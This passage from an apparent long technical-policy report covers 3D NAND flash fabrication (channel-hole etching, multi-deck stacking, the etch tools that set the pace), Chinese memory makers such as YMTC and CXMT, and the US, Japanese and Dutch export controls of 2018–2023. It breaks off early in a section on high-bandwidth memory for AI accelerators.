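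To put in the metal gates, the maker etches long slits through the stack and removes the placeholder nitride through them. The oxide films stay in place, held up by the filled channel holes. The maker coats the empty spaces with a barrier film, fills them with tungsten and then removes the tungsten from the slits so that the sheets don't touch. Toshiba's original design avoided this replacement by using polysilicon gates from the start, but cells with metal gates erase faster and work at lower voltages.

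Slits take up area that could hold cells. From the 64-layer generation on, the usual design had nine rows of channel holes between two slits. Patel and colleagues report that Micron went to 19 rows at 232 layers, and Kioxia and Western Digital to 24 at 162 layers. With more rows, the chemicals that remove the nitride and the gas that deposits the tungsten have to travel farther sideways. Thinner layers also make this sideways movement harder, according to Applied Materials, an American equipment maker.

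Each metal sheet also needs its own connection. At the edge of the cell array, the maker cuts the stack into a staircase so that every sheet sticks out beyond the one above. A single mask can make several steps. The etcher removes one pair of films, a short etch trims the mask back, and the etcher removes another pair. The maker then etches contact holes down to the steps. *3D-NAND Flash and Its Manufacturing Process* describes etching holes of different depths at once, with the shallow ones stopping at tungsten while the deep ones continue.

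The staircase stores no data, and it tends to grow with the layer count. Choe (2019), in *Comparison of Current 3D NAND Chip & Cell Architecture*, found that Samsung reduced the area it lost to the staircase by 27% between 48 and 64 layers by changing masks and processing. The loss then rose by 25% at 92 layers. Toshiba cut its loss by 45% between 48 and 64 layers, but the loss then rose by 13% at 96.

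### The aspect ratio of a channel hole

The difficulty of etching a hole depends mostly on its aspect ratio, the depth divided by the width:

aspect ratio = number of layers × layer pitch ÷ hole diameter

Semiconductor Digest gives a typical diameter of about 100 nm and reports that makers have generally kept it constant as stacks grew. The table below uses that diameter. Tan measured the layer pitches at 128 and 232 layers, while the 55 nm pitch at 96 layers is an assumption based on the pitches in later chips.

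| Layers | Layer pitch (nm) | Height (µm) | Aspect ratio, one deck | Aspect ratio per deck, two decks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | 55 (assumed) | 5.3 | 53 | 26 |
| 128 | 44 (Samsung) | 5.6 | 56 | 28 |
| 128 | 56 (Micron) | 7.2 | 72 | 36 |
| 232 | 48 (YMTC) | 11.1 | 111 | 56 |

Actual holes are deeper because they also pass through select gates and dummy layers. Tan gives depths of 6.6 µm for Samsung's 128-layer chip, 8.6 µm for Micron's and 12.4 µm for YMTC's 232-layer chip. With a diameter of 100 nm, the ratios of total depth to diameter are 66, 86 and 124.

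Deep holes cause the same problems in flash as in DRAM capacitors. According to Lam Research (2017), the leading American maker of etching machines for flash, when a hole is more than about 40 times as deep as it is wide, the uncharged reactive particles that take part in the etching can stick to the walls before they reach the bottom. Above 50 times, half of the ions may fail to reach the bottom because charge on the walls slows them. The mask wears away during etching, so a slower etch also needs a thicker mask, which makes the hole deeper still.

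Tapering also limits how deep the holes can be. SemiWiki estimated by eye that the walls of the holes in Samsung's 92-layer chip had an angle of 89.7 degrees. At that angle, a hole narrows by about 10 nm per micrometre of depth. One that is 100 nm wide at the top would close after 9.5 µm, well short of the 12.4 µm in YMTC's chip. Wider holes would help, but they would have to be farther apart. Etchers have improved since then. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *Cryogenic Etch*, a hole 100 nm wide and 10 µm deep may now deviate from its intended profile by only 10 nm.

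### From one deck to two

Patel and colleagues put the practical limit of a single etch in 2023 at 6 to 7 µm, or an aspect ratio of about 70. This limit explains much of the difference between makers at 128 layers. Samsung's thin layers kept its hole at 6.6 µm, just within the limit, and *Quick View on Samsung 128L (136T) 3D V-NAND* (Choe, 2020) confirmed that Samsung had etched all 136 gates at once. The holes in the SK hynix and Micron chips were over 8 µm deep, and both companies used two decks. Samsung also adopted a second deck at 176 layers, where its hole would have been 8.9 µm deep.

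To build two decks, the maker deposits the lower films, etches the holes and usually plugs them temporarily. It then deposits the upper films and etches a second set of holes that must line up with the first. A single deck would have required much wider holes. A hole 12.4 µm deep with a depth-to-width ratio of 70 would be 177 nm wide, and if the spacing between holes grew in proportion, each cell would take up about three times the area. That would more than cancel the gain from increasing the layer count from 128 to 232.

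The second deck adds cost because it repeats the mask, the exposure and the deep etch, and the two decks can be misaligned. In the 96-layer chip from Micron and Intel, Choe measured an offset of up to 31 nm between the decks. If both holes were 100 nm wide, only 61% of the lower opening would lie directly under the upper one. SK hynix kept the offset in its 72-layer chip to 10 nm, which would leave 87%. Misalignment narrows the path for current and creates a ledge that the films lining the hole have to cover.

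Micron and Intel put a polysilicon pad and a buffer layer between their decks, while SK hynix used neither. The Micron and Intel chip also had two dummy layers on each side of the joint, and these four layers made up almost 4% of the chip's 108 gates.

The cost that a second deck adds to a chip is less certain. Patel (2022) estimated that Samsung's 128-layer process still had the second-lowest cost per bit in the industry, even though rivals had denser chips. Samsung did not explain why it was slow to move to 176 layers. Patel suggested that two decks made the chip less economical, but also suspected problems with the process itself.

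Intel moved to three decks with its 144-layer chip. According to Tallis (2021), in *2021 NAND Flash Updates from ISSCC*, each deck had 48 layers, the same as in Intel's 96-layer chip, so Intel could largely reuse its existing process. Shorter decks also made it easier to keep cells uniform from top to bottom, which is especially useful in chips that store four bits per cell. The drawback was that Intel's plants could process fewer wafers.

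### The makers from 96 to 232 layers

The table compares the chips of each generation. Kioxia, formerly Toshiba's flash business, develops and makes flash with Western Digital, whose own flash business is now SanDisk. Densities are for chips that store three bits per cell, unless marked QLC (four bits). The dates are only roughly comparable, because some refer to production and others to products on the market or announcements.

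| Layers | Maker | Date | Decks | Storage | Bit density (Gb/mm²) | Control circuits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 92 | Samsung | 2018–2019 | 1 | Charge trap | 7.53 (QLC) | Beside cells |
| 96 | Toshiba, Western Digital | 2018–2019 | 2 | Charge trap | 5.95 | Beside cells |
| 96 | Micron, Intel | 2018–2019 | 2 | Floating gate | 6.25 | Under cells |
| 96 | SK hynix | 2019 | 2 | Charge trap | 8.4 (QLC) | Under cells |
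| 112 | Kioxia, Western Digital | by 2021 | 2 | Charge trap | – | Beside cells |
| 128 | Samsung | 2020 | 1 | Charge trap | 6.96 | Beside cells |
| 128 | SK hynix | 2020 | 2 | Charge trap | 8.13 | Under cells |
| 128 | Micron | by 2021 | 2 | Charge trap | 7.75 | Under cells |
| 144 | Intel | 2021 | 3 | Floating gate | 13.8 (QLC) | Under cells |
| 162 | Kioxia, Western Digital | announced 2021 | 2 | Charge trap | 10.4 | Under cells |
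| 176 | Micron | late 2020 | 2 | Charge trap | 10.27 | Under cells |
| 176 | SK hynix | developed December 2020 | 2 | Charge trap | 11.01 | Under cells |
| 176 | Samsung | by 2022 | 2 | Charge trap | 10.87 | Under cells |
| 232 | Micron | July 2022 | 2 | Charge trap | 14.6 | Under cells |
| 236 | Samsung | November 2022 | 2 | Charge trap | over 14.5 (expected) | Under cells |
| 238 | SK hynix | planned for early 2023 | 2 | Charge trap | 14.75 (estimate) | Under cells |

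Choe's 2019 survey and Tallis cover most of the chips up to 112 layers, as well as Intel's 144-layer chip. Tan measured the 128-layer and 176-layer chips and gave the estimates for Samsung and SK hynix above 200 layers. The figures for the 162-layer chip come from Tallis and TechInsights' *Upcoming New 3D NAND TLC Devices*. Smith's *Micron's 232 Layer NAND Now Shipping* (2022) describes Micron's newest chip as two decks of 116 layers. The dates for SK hynix's two latest chips come from Wccftech's *SK hynix Pushing NAND To The Limits*, and the date for Samsung's latest chip comes from TechInsights' *Samsung K9DYGY8J5B-CCK0 236L 1Tb 3D NAND Process Flow Analysis*.

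Samsung led flash technology up to 128 layers, then lost its lead. It announced 176-layer drives for 2021, but Patel reported in August 2022 that nobody taking drives apart had found a 176-layer chip from Samsung. By then Micron had begun shipping 232-layer flash in limited quantities. Micron had given up floating gates at 128 layers, after ending its flash partnership with Intel.

### Control circuits under the cells

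A flash chip needs sense amplifiers, buffers for incoming and outgoing data, and charge pumps that produce the high voltages for writing. Samsung and Toshiba put these circuits beside the cells in their early stacked chips. Micron and Intel put most of them under the cells from their first stacked generation, and Choe found that the cell array took up 92% of their 64-layer die. SK hynix followed at 96 layers, Kioxia and Western Digital at 162, and Samsung at 176. YMTC instead made the circuits on a separate wafer and bonded it to the cells.

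Moving the circuits also made chips faster, because the extra room for circuitry let makers divide a chip into four planes, or sections that work independently, instead of the previously common two. Micron's 232-layer chip has six planes.

The extra space soon runs out, though. Micron's 512 Gb die shrank from 66 mm² at 128 layers to 50 mm² at 176, which left a quarter less area beneath the cells for circuits serving the same number of bits. The circuits also have to survive the processing of the stack above them, which limits how advanced their transistors can be. Samsung also had to fit large capacitors for its charge pumps under the array, where it could no longer build them from tall metal structures.

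### More layers, lower density

A flash chip with more layers does not always store more bits per square millimetre. *YMTC 232L Xtacking3.0* (Choe, 2023) gives 14.9 Gb/mm² for Micron's 176-layer QLC chip and 14.6 for its 232-layer chip. The 232-layer chip has 32% more layers and 31% more cells in the same area, but each cell holds three bits instead of the four in a QLC cell.

Cell density also depends on more than the layer count. Intel's 144-layer chip stores four bits per cell, so its 13.8 Gb/mm² works out to 3.45 billion cells per square millimetre. The same calculation for Micron's 176-layer chip, which stores three bits per cell, gives 3.42 billion.

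Some comparisons of storage density rely on prototypes. Samsung presented a 128-layer design at a conference in 2019 with 5 Gb/mm², less than the 5.95 Gb/mm² of Toshiba's 96-layer chip, but the 128-layer chip it later sold reached 6.96 Gb/mm². Among newer designs above 300 layers, one with more layers has again had a lower density. Tom's Hardware's *Kioxia and Sandisk sample world's densest 3D NAND* reports more than 29 Gb/mm² for a 332-layer chip, while its *Samsung unveils 10th Gen V-NAND* reports 28 Gb/mm² for a Samsung design with over 400 layers.

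### The machines that set the pace

Flash makers still need good DUV scanners because the bitlines have a pitch of 38 or 39 nm, which requires double patterning with immersion lithography. The channel holes are much easier to print. If they are packed in a hexagonal pattern with 0.020 µm² per hole, their centres are about 150 nm apart, more than twice the smallest pitch that one immersion exposure can print. These dimensions barely changed between 128 and 232 layers, so makers could use the same class of scanner for each new generation and didn't need EUV.

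Deposition and etching improved. Patel and colleagues estimate that flash density rose by about 30% a year after 2013 and that the cost per bit fell by about 21% a year. From 2018 to 2022, makers spent roughly $15 billion a year on equipment, yet their total output capacity in bits grew by more than 30% a year.

Lam Research supplied most of the critical machines. A Lam presentation from the same conference (Lam Research, 2017) lists the company's tools for etching the channel holes, slits, staircases and deep contacts. Lam also sold machines for depositing the films. Applied Materials supplied hard masks and the insulating material that fills the space above the staircase. Semiconductor Digest reports that more than 7,500 of Lam's deep-etching chambers are in production use.

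Lam began using cryogenic etching in volume in 2019. The process cools the wafer below 0°C so that more reactive particles settle on the bottom of the hole. Lam claims its current version etches 2.5 times as fast as conventional methods. Tokyo Electron, a Japanese rival, announced its own process in 2023. It can etch 10 µm in 33 minutes, according to TechPowerUp's *Tokyo Electron Develops Memory Channel Hole Etching for 400+ Layer 3D NAND* (2023).

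Even at 33 minutes per wafer, a chamber can process only about 1,300 wafers a month if it never stops. A plant that starts 100,000 wafers a month would need at least 76 chambers for the channel holes of one deck, and as many again for a second deck of the same depth. The slits and contacts need deep etching too. The supply of etching machines limits both the height of a stack and the number of wafers a plant can produce.

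An export control on flash therefore has to cover different machines from one on the finest DRAM. Blocking EUV scanners would not stop a flash maker from adding layers, but blocking deep etchers and deposition systems could. As Patel described it in August 2022, China could not import EUV scanners, but machines for stacked flash were not yet under export controls. SK hynix expected its DRAM plant in China to fall behind without EUV and planned to convert it to flash.

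The separation is incomplete, because DRAM makers also use deep etching and precise deposition for their capacitors. A broad control on the machines for these steps would affect both industries. A control on only the most capable etchers would still let flash makers add decks. Intel's 144-layer chip used three 48-layer decks, and Solidigm, which took over Intel's flash business, designed a 192-layer chip with four. With a layer pitch of 55 nm, a hole through a 48-layer deck has an aspect ratio of about 26, far below what etchers could manage in 2017.

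Adding decks this way is expensive. Patel and colleagues report that the five-bit-per-cell version of Solidigm's 192-layer chip would not reach large volumes because it cost too much. A maker without the best etchers can still reach a high layer count, but it has to do more processing on every wafer and align more joints.

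## Chinese memory makers and the first American limits, 2016 to 2023

Before 2016, no Chinese company was making its own DRAM or stacked flash in volume. That year, local governments and state funds backed three new companies that planned to do so. Fujian Jinhua and CXMT chose DRAM, and YMTC chose flash. All three depended on American, Japanese and Dutch machines, so foreign governments could hold them back by restricting machines, spare parts and maintenance engineers. The United States did this to Jinhua in 2018 and to much of the Chinese memory industry from October 2022.

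### Fujian Jinhua

Jinhua had no DRAM technology of its own and hired United Microelectronics (UMC), a Taiwanese contract chipmaker, to develop it. Micron sued both companies in California in December 2017, accusing them of stealing its trade secrets. A counter-suit in China led to a block on sales of Micron products there (WorldECR, 2018).

On 30 October 2018, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes export controls, put Jinhua on its Entity List. Exporters need a licence to supply organisations on this list. *Addition of an Entity to the Entity List* (2018) applied this requirement to every item subject to American export rules, with no exceptions and a presumption that BIS would refuse applications. BIS can list a company without a court ruling if it has reasonable cause to believe that the company poses a significant risk to American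 security or foreign policy.

The Department of Commerce listed Jinhua largely for economic reasons, and how advanced the company's chips were played no part in the decision. The department's *Addition of Fujian Jinhua Integrated Circuit Company, Ltd* (2018) describes a company close to completing a large DRAM plant, probably with American technology, and calls this a threat to the "long term economic viability" of American firms that supply memory for military systems. Lawder's *U.S. restricts exports to Chinese semiconductor firm Fujian Jinhua* (2018) reports that officials feared cheap Chinese chips would drive those firms out of business.

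UMC suspended its work for Jinhua within days, before the plant had reached volume production. In the criminal cases, UMC pleaded guilty to a trade-secret charge in 2020 and paid a $60 million fine, but an American judge acquitted Jinhua in 2024.

### CXMT and the Qimonda files

CXMT, based in Hefei, bought much of its early technology. Qimonda, a German DRAM maker that Infineon had spun off, became insolvent in 2009. CXMT's chairman, Zhu Yiming, said in 2019 that the company had obtained more than 10 million Qimonda documents, about 2.8 terabytes. Later that year CXMT also licensed patents from a subsidiary of the Canadian company WiLAN, which had bought Qimonda's portfolio from Infineon.

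Qimonda was an early developer of the buried wordline, a gate set in a trench, which all three leading DRAM makers now use. But its most advanced process was at 46 nm. CXMT's first commercial chip, an 8 Gb DDR4 die that entered production in September 2019, was at 19 nm. Files from 2009 could have given CXMT a cell design and a legal right to use it, but not a complete 19 nm process. CXMT also hired experienced engineers from other makers. In January 2024, South Korean prosecutors charged a former Samsung manager with passing details of Samsung's 18 nm DRAM process to CXMT.

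Samsung had begun mass production at 18 nm in April 2016, so CXMT started about three and a half years behind. CXMT was moving to a 17 nm process from the second quarter of 2022, according to TrendForce's analysis in StorageNewsletter's *US Department of Commerce Again Imposes Restrictions on China* (2022).

### YMTC and Xtacking

YMTC grew out of XMC, a chip plant in Wuhan that made an older type of flash. YMTC's owners included the state-backed chip group Tsinghua Unigroup and China's national chip fund. After making a 32-layer chip in small numbers, the company announced a new design called Xtacking in August 2018.

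Other makers were then moving a chip's control circuits underneath its cells, where the circuits have to survive the heat of building the stack. YMTC avoided the problem by making cells and circuits on separate wafers and joining them by hybrid bonding, which connects two wafers through direct copper and oxide contacts, without solder. The process runs as follows:

1. On one wafer, YMTC builds the stack of cells in the usual way, with channel holes, metal gates and a staircase. It adds wiring and covers the surface with oxide that has small copper contacts set into it.
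2. On a second wafer, it makes the sense amplifiers, data buffers, charge pumps and other circuits with an ordinary logic process. This wafer gets the same kind of surface, with its copper contacts in mirror image.
3. A polishing machine makes both surfaces extremely flat. It leaves the copper slightly lower than the oxide, so that the contacts don't hold the wafers apart.
4. A plasma treatment makes the oxide reactive. A bonding machine turns one wafer over, aligns it with the other and presses them together, and the two oxide surfaces stick at room temperature.
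5. A furnace heats the pair to a few hundred degrees Celsius. Copper expands more than oxide, so the facing contacts close the gap and fuse. Each fused contact becomes a wire between cells and circuits.
6. YMTC grinds one wafer thin from the back, adds connections to the outside and cuts the bonded pair into dies.

Because the circuits never go through the high-temperature steps, they can use faster transistors. YMTC can also develop and process the two wafers in parallel, which it said would cut development time by three months and production time by 20%. In 2018 it promised data rates of up to 3 gigabits per second on each connection, but its later 128-layer and 232-layer chips reached only 1.6 and 2.4.

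However, each finished wafer of flash uses two wafers, which complicates comparisons of capacity in wafer starts. YMTC also bonds whole wafers, so it cannot match good dies with good dies, and the yields of the two wafers multiply. If 90% of the dies on each wafer work and the faults are unrelated, only 81% of the pairs will work.

### From 64 to 232 layers

YMTC began mass production of its first Xtacking chip in 2019 and more than tripled bit density in three years. TechInsights measured the density of the 64-layer chip, and the other two densities come from Tan's comparison.

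| Layers | Capacity (Gb) | Milestone | Bit density (Gb/mm²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 256 | Mass production announced September 2019 | 4.42 |
| 128 | 512 | Announced April 2020 | 8.47 |
| 232 | 1,024 | Announced August 2022 | 15.03 |

When YMTC was making 64-layer chips, its rivals were already selling chips with more than 90 layers. Its 128-layer chip was denser than the 128-layer chips from Samsung, Micron and SK hynix, though Micron and SK hynix were moving to 176 layers. YMTC announced its 232-layer chip only weeks after Micron began shipping one.

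Teardowns confirmed that the announced chips had reached products on sale. TechInsights found the 128-layer chip in a consumer drive from the Chinese brand Asgard. In November 2022 it found the 232-layer chip in a 2-terabyte drive sold by HikSemi, a brand of the surveillance-camera maker Hikvision. This was the first chip with more than 200 layers that TechInsights had found in a retail product. A single retail drive shows that YMTC could make the chip and was willing to sell it, but not how many it made or what share worked.

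### The limits of October 2022

On 7 October 2022, BIS restricted supplies to plants in China that make advanced chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) gives the thresholds:

- DRAM with a half-pitch of 18 nm or less
- NAND flash with 128 layers or more
- logic chips at 16 or 14 nm and below, or with non-planar transistors, which rise above the surface of the silicon

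The memory limits depend on what a plant makes. They required an American licence to supply a Chinese plant that produced 232-layer flash, but they did not stop Chinese companies from buying such chips from Micron, or YMTC from selling its own.

BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) added an entry to the agency's control list for certain chipmaking tools, which then needed a licence for any destination in China. It also created an end-use rule. An exporter who knew that a plant made chips beyond the limits needed a licence to supply it with anything subject to American export rules, down to ordinary parts. Those rules cover goods made in the United States and some foreign goods with American content or technology.

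A third set of restrictions required "US persons", meaning American companies, citizens and permanent residents, to get a licence to ship, service or help to supply goods for the same plants, even if the goods had no American content. An American engineer could therefore need a licence to maintain a Japanese etching machine that was itself outside the export rules.

Exporters also had to consider plants whose products they couldn't identify. The table summarises the rules as Arnold & Porter's *US Government Expands Export Controls on Semiconductor and Supercomputer Items* (2022) describes them. "Chipmaking goods" means production equipment, materials, software and technology on the control list.

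| Activity | Plant makes chips beyond the limits | Exporter cannot tell | Plant makes only older chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplying tools on the new list | Licence | Licence | Licence |
| Supplying other goods subject to US rules | Licence | Licence for chipmaking goods | No licence under this rule |
| US persons helping to supply other foreign goods | Licence | Licence for chipmaking goods | No licence under this rule |

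BIS would normally refuse licences for Chinese-owned plants. It would decide case by case for plants in China owned by companies from the United States and allied countries, including the Korean memory makers. BIS expected the end-use rule for chip plants and toolmakers to add 25 licence applications a year, compared with 1,600 for its new controls on advanced computing chips.

For memory, the end-use rule and the limits on US persons mattered more than the new list of tools. The list concentrated on machines for depositing metals such as cobalt, mainly for logic chips, and did not include the deep etchers that make channel holes. A flash plant could lose access to those etchers only because of what it produced.

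BIS declined to publish a list of the plants concerned, although several companies asked for one. It acknowledged in *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) that uncertainty might lead exporters to give up legal sales or apply for licences they didn't need. It also refused to accept a customer's written assurance as sufficient proof. The rules therefore pressured Chinese plants to disclose what they made, since a supplier that couldn't find out had to treat many of its goods as restricted.

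### Where the limits fell

The flash limit covered products that YMTC was already making. Its 128-layer chip was exactly at the threshold, and its 232-layer chip was far above it. To get below the limit, YMTC would have had to return to something like its 64-layer chip, which needs 3.4 times as much silicon per bit as the 232-layer chip.

The DRAM limit fell between the 19 nm process CXMT was using and the 17 nm process it was moving to, at least going by their names. CXMT had bought machines in anticipation of controls, but TrendForce judged that it did not have enough. TrendForce also expected CXMT to have trouble equipping the second phase of its Hefei site and another plant it was discussing with SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker.

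Relative to what the leading makers could produce, the DRAM limit was stricter than the flash limit. Samsung had reached 18 nm DRAM in 2016, six years before the rule, while SK hynix had announced mass production of the first 128-layer flash only in June 2019. BIS thus left China's flash industry closer to the leading makers than its DRAM industry, as it already was.

The 18 nm threshold can also be justified on technical grounds. Double patterning with an immersion scanner reaches its limit at a half-pitch of about 18 nm, so a maker needs quadruple patterning or EUV for anything finer. BIS did not give this as its reason, and the match may be a coincidence.

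The number was less precise than it looked, because the 2022 rule did not define half-pitch. After a company asked for a method, BIS adopted one in its 2023 revision:

half-pitch = √(cell area ÷ cell size factor)

The cell size factor is 6 for the usual 6F² layout, so the limit corresponds to a cell area of 1,944 nm². Because actual cells are larger than the ideal layout, the formula gives higher values than the makers' own figures. Applying it to the cell areas that teardowns found for the leading makers gives:

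| Chip | Usual figure (nm) | Cell area (nm²) | Half-pitch by the BIS formula (nm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung 1x | 18 | 2,592 | 20.8 |
| Samsung 1y | 17 | 2,300 | 19.6 |
| Samsung 1z | about 16 | 1,970 | 18.1 |
| Micron 1α | 14.4 | 1,672 | 16.7 |

By this formula, even Samsung's 1z chip falls just outside the controls, though a small measurement error could reverse the result. A Chinese DRAM chip with a cell as large as Samsung's 1y would also be outside them, even if its maker called the process 17 nm. The revision may therefore have moved the effective limit by as much as three generations, from 1x to 1α, compared with a simple reading of node names. BIS replaced this test in December 2024.

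The flash limit was also ambiguous, though less so. The definition sets it at "128 layers or more" without specifying whether to count all the gates or only those that store data. Samsung's 128-layer chip has 136 gates, so a chip with 120 active layers and the same eight extra gates would reach the limit only if all gates were counted.

### The reasons for the limits

BIS justified the controls mainly on military grounds. It argued that China's policy of "military-civil fusion" made it hard to tell civilian customers from military ones, and that advanced chips could help China model nuclear explosions, simulate missiles and process intelligence. For memory, it cited future weapons' need for fast, high-volume data storage. These arguments explain why BIS might want to control memory, but not why it set the thresholds at 18 nm for DRAM and 128 layers for flash.

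One company objected that there was no security reason to restrict sales to flash plants, because flash was widely available, and that the rule would only help foreign competitors. BIS replied that the 128-layer threshold separated memory "easily obtained on the open market" from the kind that raised security concerns.

This distinction is hard to defend. Samsung, SK hynix and Micron had all sold 128-layer flash by 2021, and anyone could buy a Micron drive with 176 layers. More layers mainly make storage cheaper and more compact. An army limited to 128-layer chips would need about 1.8 times as much silicon to store the same data as one using YMTC's 232-layer chips. That would be inconvenient, but it would rarely determine whether a weapon works.

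The limits make more sense as an attempt to hold back an industry. Arnold & Porter reported that BIS officials, at a public briefing on the rule, cited National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan's aim to "maintain as large of a lead as possible" in key technologies, including advanced memory. YMTC was an obvious target by that standard because it had almost caught up with the leading flash makers.

### Engineers leave and Apple withdraws

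The restrictions on US persons took effect on 12 October 2022 and affected YMTC almost immediately. Bloomberg's *US Chip Suppliers Pull Back From China’s Yangtze Memory After Biden Ban*, which relied on unnamed sources, reported that Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, an American company that makes machines to inspect and measure wafers, began or prepared to withdraw their employees. SupplyChainBrain's *U.S. Suppliers Halt Operations at Top Chinese Memory Chip Maker*, summarising a Wall Street Journal report, says that dozens of support staff were leaving and that upgrades to machines already at YMTC had been paused.

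BIS notes that toolmakers usually keep staff at a customer's plant to help run the equipment. Without them, the plant can keep running its machines, but its own staff must diagnose faults, replace worn parts and adjust processes. Installing new machines is even harder. Losing this support would matter most for YMTC's newest chip, where small errors can ruin a channel hole more than 12 micrometres deep.

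The rule affected Chinese chip firms' own staff as well as visiting technicians, because many senior managers and engineers at these firms were American citizens or held green cards. American employees at YMTC and CXMT reportedly resigned, according to an IDTechEx analysis published by Evertiq. *Tech war*, by Pan, Cao and Qu, describes how even ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced scanners, reportedly stopped its American staff from serving Chinese customers.

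The cost is clearest at Lam, which stopped shipments and support where the rules required and expected to lose $2 billion to $2.5 billion of revenue in 2023, according to Caixin's *China Chip Gear Ban May Whack $2.5 Billion Off Lam’s Revenue* (2022). China had accounted for about 30% of its business. In December, a source at Lam told Yuan that the company was laying off staff in China, mainly those who had served two Chinese memory makers.

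YMTC also lost Apple, which could have become its most important foreign customer. YMTC's 128-layer flash had passed Apple's months-long tests for use in iPhones, according to a report cited by the South China Morning Post. Inquirer Business' *Apple freezes plans to use China's YMTC chips* (2022), citing Nikkei, reports that Apple had planned to start with phones sold in China and was considering buying up to 40% of the flash for all iPhones from YMTC. By 17 October, Apple had put the plan on hold.

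No rule prohibited Apple from buying YMTC's chips. But on the day BIS announced its limits, it also put YMTC on the Unverified List, which names companies whose use of American goods BIS has been unable to check. Clarke reports in *Advanced logic, memory, YMTC come under China export controls* that YMTC had been close to becoming an approved supplier. A phone maker needs a supplier that can deliver for years, and YMTC could no longer be sure of its access to chipmaking machines. Political pressure may also have contributed, since members of Congress had publicly criticised the plan.

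### YMTC on the Entity List

On 16 December 2022, BIS moved YMTC from the Unverified List to the Entity List, together with its Japanese subsidiary and Hefei Core Storage Electronic. BIS's *Additions and Revisions to the Entity List* (2022) cites a risk that the companies would divert goods to others already on the list, including Huawei and Hikvision. BIS said the move was unrelated to the unfinished check. HikSemi's use of YMTC flash shows a commercial link between YMTC and Hikvision. BIS did not mention that link, however, and buying YMTC's chips is different from receiving American goods through YMTC.

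Under the October rule's layer limit, YMTC could in principle have bought American equipment for a separate plant making 64-layer flash. After the listing, its suppliers needed a licence for any goods subject to American rules, whatever the plant made. Alper (2022) notes in *Biden blacklists China's YMTC, crackdowns on AI chip sector* that such licences were difficult to obtain. CXMT was not on the list and could still buy equipment for plants that stayed within the DRAM limit.

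BIS gave the AI chip designer Cambricon, listed on the same day as YMTC, its strictest form of listing, which extends American jurisdiction to many goods made abroad with American technology. YMTC's listing did not include this extension, so the company could still buy foreign machines that were outside the American rules, provided no US person took part.

### Dutch, Japanese and revised American controls in 2023

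American companies had warned BIS that unilateral controls would lead Chinese plants to replace American machines with ones from other countries. The risk was real for memory, since Tokyo Electron competes with Lam in etching and ASML dominates advanced lithography. Japan and the Netherlands introduced their own controls in 2023.

Japan began to require export licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment on 23 July, including machines for lithography, etching, deposition, cleaning, heat treatment and inspection. The Dutch controls followed on 1 September and covered ASML's more advanced immersion scanners, from the NXT:2000i onwards, as well as some deposition tools. The Dutch government had already kept EUV scanners out of China. Neither country named China in its rules, and neither copied the limits that the Americans had placed on their own citizens.

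BIS's revision took effect on 17 November 2023 and added deep-etching machines to the control list. BIS had removed controls on this general kind of etcher in 2015 because countries outside the main international export-control agreement could supply it. The new entry covers machines that can etch insulating materials to an aspect ratio above 30 with an opening less than 100 nm wide. To be covered, a machine must also have a pulsed radio-frequency power source and gas valves that switch in under 300 milliseconds.

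An aspect ratio of 30 is low for modern flash. It limits a hole about 100 nm wide to a depth of 3 micrometres. At the 48 nm layer pitch of YMTC's 232-layer chip, that is enough for 62 layers, so the chip would need four decks instead of two, even without counting its extra gates. YMTC could still build a tall stack under the control, but it would have to repeat the masks, etches and alignments for two more decks. DRAM makers also need aspect ratios above 30 for their capacitors.

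Because the etchers were now on the list, exporters needed a licence to send them to any plant in China, including those making chips below the memory limits. BIS would consider applications for the older plants case by case. It also extended the tool controls from China and Macau to other countries under American arms embargoes, which made it harder to route machines through them.

The revision also covered immersion scanners that the Dutch rules had left out. The Dutch controls applied only to machines with an overlay, or alignment error, of 1.50 nm or less. BIS set its limit at 2.4 nm, which brought in ASML's older NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i. Both could be used for double and quadruple patterning, though their larger alignment errors make it harder to get a good yield.

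BIS abolished the usual allowance for American content in foreign-made scanners within this added range. Even a small amount would now bring a scanner under American rules if it was going to a plant that made chips beyond the limits, unless the exporting country had an equivalent control. ASML could still sell these scanners to Chinese plants making older chips.

BIS relaxed some other rules. Americans working for companies based in the United States or allied countries no longer needed licences under the US-person limits, although their employers still had to follow the rules on goods. BIS also said it would normally approve an American export if a foreign machine outside its jurisdiction could do the same job. Refusing Lam a licence would achieve little if Tokyo Electron could legally supply the plant instead.

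## High-bandwidth memory becomes part of AI accelerators, 2015 to 2024

The US export controls of 2022 and 2023 covered chipmaking machines and powerful AI processors, but Chinese companies could still buy memory from abroad. HBM, the stacked DRAM beside the processor, was the most important memory for AI. SK hynix began developing HBM in 2009 and had its first product in 2013. AMD put HBM into a graphics card in 2015. Since then, all the leading accelerators for training AI models have adopted it, as Patel, Xie and Bennett report in *Scaling the Memory Wall* (2025).

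### Why training needs memory bandwidth

A processor cannot calculate faster than its memory supplies numbers. How much this matters depends on how many operations it performs on each byte it receives, which engineers call arithmetic intensity:

arithmetic intensity = arithmetic operations ÷ bytes moved to or from memory

NVIDIA lists a speed of 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second for the H100, its main accelerator in 2023, but only for matrices with zeros in a set pattern. The speed for ordinary matrices is half that, about 989 trillion. The memory delivers 3.35 trillion bytes per second, so a calculation on ordinary matrices that performs fewer than about 295 operations per byte leaves the arithmetic units idle while data arrives.

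Most of the arithmetic in a language model is multiplying a matrix of weights (the values the model learns) by data for a batch of tokens (words or parts of words). A weight matrix of 8,192 by 8,192 numbers, at two bytes each, takes up 134 megabytes (MB). The chip has to load all of it however many tokens it processes, while the amount of arithmetic grows with every token. The last column of the table replaces the H100's HBM with eight modules of DDR5. Each module delivers 51 gigabytes per second (GB/s), according to Ma and Patterson of Google in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (2026). All times in the table are for the best case, in which each value crosses the memory connection only once.

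| Tokens in the batch | Data moved (MB) | Arithmetic (µs) | Transfer from HBM (µs) | Transfer from DDR5 (µs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 134 | 0.14 | 40 | 329 |
| 300 | 144 | 41 | 43 | 353 |
| 4,096 | 268 | 556 | 80 | 658 |

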